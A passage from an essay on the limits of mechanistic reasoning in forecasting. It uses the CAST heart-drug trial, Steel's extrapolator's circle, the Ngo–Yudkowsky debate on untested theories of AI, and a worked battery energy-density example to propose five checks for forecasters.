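The death rate was 8.3 percent among patients on the drugs and 3.5 percent among those on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

The argument for the drugs had three steps:

1. The drugs suppress extra beats.
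2. Suppressing extra beats prevents fatal fibrillation.
3. The drugs do nothing else that kills as many people as they save.

Doctors had confirmed the first step in every patient who entered the main trial. They had a correlation for the second, but extra beats could also be just a sign of a badly damaged heart, in which case removing them would save nobody. The third step was missing. These drugs block sodium channels, which are protein pores, and this slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. Near scarred tissue, a slow signal can travel in a loop and return to muscle that is ready to contract again. The loop then repeats and can turn into fibrillation. This process is the leading explanation for the deaths.

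The trial measured only the net effect, so it doesn't show whether the second step was false. If suppressing extra beats alone would have halved the death rate, from 3.5 to about 1.8 percent, then the drugs' other effects added 6.5 points. If suppressing them would have made no difference, the other effects added 4.8 points. Either way, the argument failed because the drugs had effects outside the chain of causes that doctors were considering.

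A third drug, moricizine, hadn't shown the same harm, and the researchers kept testing it. In the first two weeks of a follow-up trial, 17 of 665 patients taking it died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 not taking it.

### Extrapolating from a mechanism

Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson made the general case for caution in a 2013 paper, *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. They asked whether knowing a mechanism lets doctors apply a study's results to a different group of patients. Three of the four difficulties they described are that knowledge of mechanisms is usually incomplete, that what scientists learn about a mechanism in a laboratory may not hold outside it, and that mechanisms can behave paradoxically, as when a drug for irregular heartbeats causes them.

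The last difficulty is what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that a result in rats applies to people, a researcher has to know that the mechanism works the same way in both, but if she already knew how it works in people, she wouldn't need to study rats.

In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, Steel argues that there is a way out of the circle. The researcher needs to compare only the stages of the mechanism where the two are likely to differ. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. In rats, mice and humans, liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a form that damages DNA. Other enzymes neutralise that form, and they do this much faster in mice than in rats. Human livers are also slow at it, so the rat is the better guide to the danger for people. If aflatoxin affects cancer only by damaging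 DNA, the researcher can skip the earlier stages and compare the amount of damage.

Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms can reduce the problem of extrapolation once people have dealt with the difficulties, so their disagreement with Steel is fairly narrow. His method would have helped with CAST only if somebody had listed slow conduction near scars as a stage to compare.

Forecasters of technology are in a harder position than Steel's researcher, who can examine a human liver today, because they can't examine one side of their comparison, an economy in which AI does most of the research. They can look at early versions of individual stages, such as how much AI already speeds up research inside one company, but have to leave the rest open.

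### Whether a theory needs advance predictions

In a written discussion in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far to trust a causal theory that hasn't yielded successful predictions. The theory was expected utility theory, in which an agent multiplies each outcome's value by its probability to decide which plans to put its resources into. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can solve many new kinds of problem to choose in roughly this way, which is partly why he expects such AI to be so dangerous. Ngo asked what successful predictions people had made with the theory.

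Yudkowsky replied that the theory makes few surprising predictions because it is so simple. It predicts, for example, that someone whom a regulation stops from making money will look for a way around it. He thinks this prediction still counts, even though people already knew it was true. He compared it with evolutionary psychology's prediction that people enjoy sex. That prediction is evidence, however obvious it sounds, because without evolution, minds might just as well have enjoyed rolling down hills.

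Yudkowsky also argued that there are only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that scientists have already seen the results of both. He thought that anyone who refuses to reason from them while waiting for better evidence will end up using some other theory without admitting it. He said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but without one he lowers his confidence and keeps reasoning, as people do about most things. He would dismiss a perpetual motion machine outright, but about AI he says only that things look a certain way and that a surprise is possible.

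Ngo agreed that fitting known data is evidence, but he worried that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen. He said advance predictions are "approximately the only reliable way" to avoid this. He expects a deep theory to be useful in unexpected places, as probability theory was. He said that if there are only two examples, the failure to use the theory to predict something new about either is a serious omission. Ngo's main question was whether Yudkowsky had correctly derived his conclusions about AI from the theory, and obvious predictions about people don't test that.

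An earlier exchange in the discussion supports Ngo. Yudkowsky said that his old argument about AI improving itself was sound on its own subject, but that companies first got powerful AI in a duller way, by adding computing power. Ngo answered that the argument was wrong because it assumed, without saying so, that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky accepted this and said that one learns to state such premises out loud. The case for the heart drugs had a similar unstated premise.

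Yudkowsky also gives weight to advance predictions. In 2017 he wrote that he wanted to see the code for AI experiments before hearing the results, to test his own foresight. In a related conversation with Ngo, he treated GPT-3's abilities as some evidence for the views of Dario (presumably Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic), who had made something like an advance prediction about them.

Wentworth later proposed a prediction that might satisfy Ngo. Bacteria can often turn one nutrient into another and back again, which wastes energy if both reactions run at once. Expected utility theory implies that one could assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction that destroys value. If biologists found an exception with no hidden purpose they could identify, Wentworth would count that heavily against the theory. This is a proper test of whether evolved organisms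 use resources as the theory predicts, but whether a trained AI becomes dangerous depends on further steps that it wouldn't test.

Ngo has the stronger argument about what other people should believe. Someone who has worked with a theory for years may have good reasons for trusting it that are hard to convey, but outsiders can't tell such reasons from the mere feeling of understanding that Rozenblit and Keil's subjects had about zippers. Yudkowsky is right that a decision can't always wait until the theory is tested. An untested theory can support a warning or a rough prediction of the direction of change, but hardly a confident forecast.

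### Five checks

A forecaster can guard against these failures with five checks. They overlap with Heck's (2026) advice in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientists should write their theories as formal models and record their predictions before collecting data.

1. **Predict something about the insides, then look.** Cagnetta and colleagues did this when they used measurements of text to predict how fast a language model's loss would fall. A correct forecast of the output alone could come from a wrong mechanism.
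2. **Run the model on older data.** A hindcast can reveal a bad parameter years before the forecast falls due. It is most convincing if the modeller fixed the parameters before seeing the outcomes, and it can't show what happens under conditions that the old data never included.
3. **Do a sensitivity analysis.** This means changing the parameters one at a time, each across its plausible range, to see which ones move the forecast. Davidson's model, for example, is very sensitive to how quickly research gets harder, so a forecaster who uses it should spend her time on that parameter. Parameters that matter only in combination need changing together.
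4. **Mark the steps that have no gears.** Next to "suppressing extra beats prevents deaths", a doctor would have had to write "correlation only". The list should also include the premise that nothing outside the model will interfere.
5. **Compare the answer with the trend, and explain any gap.**

The last check takes some work, as this example with round but realistic numbers shows. Suppose a lithium-ion battery cell stores 250 watt-hours per kilogram, and this figure has been growing by 5 percent a year. If that growth continues, a cell will store about 407 watt-hours per kilogram in ten years (250 × 1.05¹⁰).

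A gears-level model starts from the materials that store the charge. To store one ampere-hour, the cell needs 5 grams of material in its positive electrode and 2.9 grams of graphite in its negative one. At 3.7 volts, an ampere-hour is 3.7 watt-hours, so these materials store 3.7 watt-hours per 7.9 grams, or about 470 watt-hours per kilogram. They make up 53 percent of the mass of a present cell, and the rest is casing, metal foil and liquid, so the whole cell stores about 250 watt-hours per kilogram. If engineers could raise the share to 70 percent, the cell would store about 330, well short of the trend.

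The forecaster's model assumes today's materials, while the trend may include the effect of past changes in materials. So she should look for a change that would close the gap between 330 and 407, rather than just average them. Replacing most of the graphite with silicon would cut the negative electrode's material from 2.9 grams to about 0.7. Even if the voltage fell to 3.5, the materials would then store about 610 watt-hours per kilogram, and the cell about 430.

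The trend can therefore continue, but only if silicon or an equally good material can be made to work within ten years. Silicon swells to several times its volume as the battery charges, which damages the electrode, so she can ask battery engineers how close they are to solving that problem. She can also check how much of the past growth of 5 percent a year came from new materials. If most of it did, she has some reason to expect another such change and forecast something near 400. If nearly all of it came from lighter casings and thinner foil, she should expect the trend to slow as the cell approaches 330.
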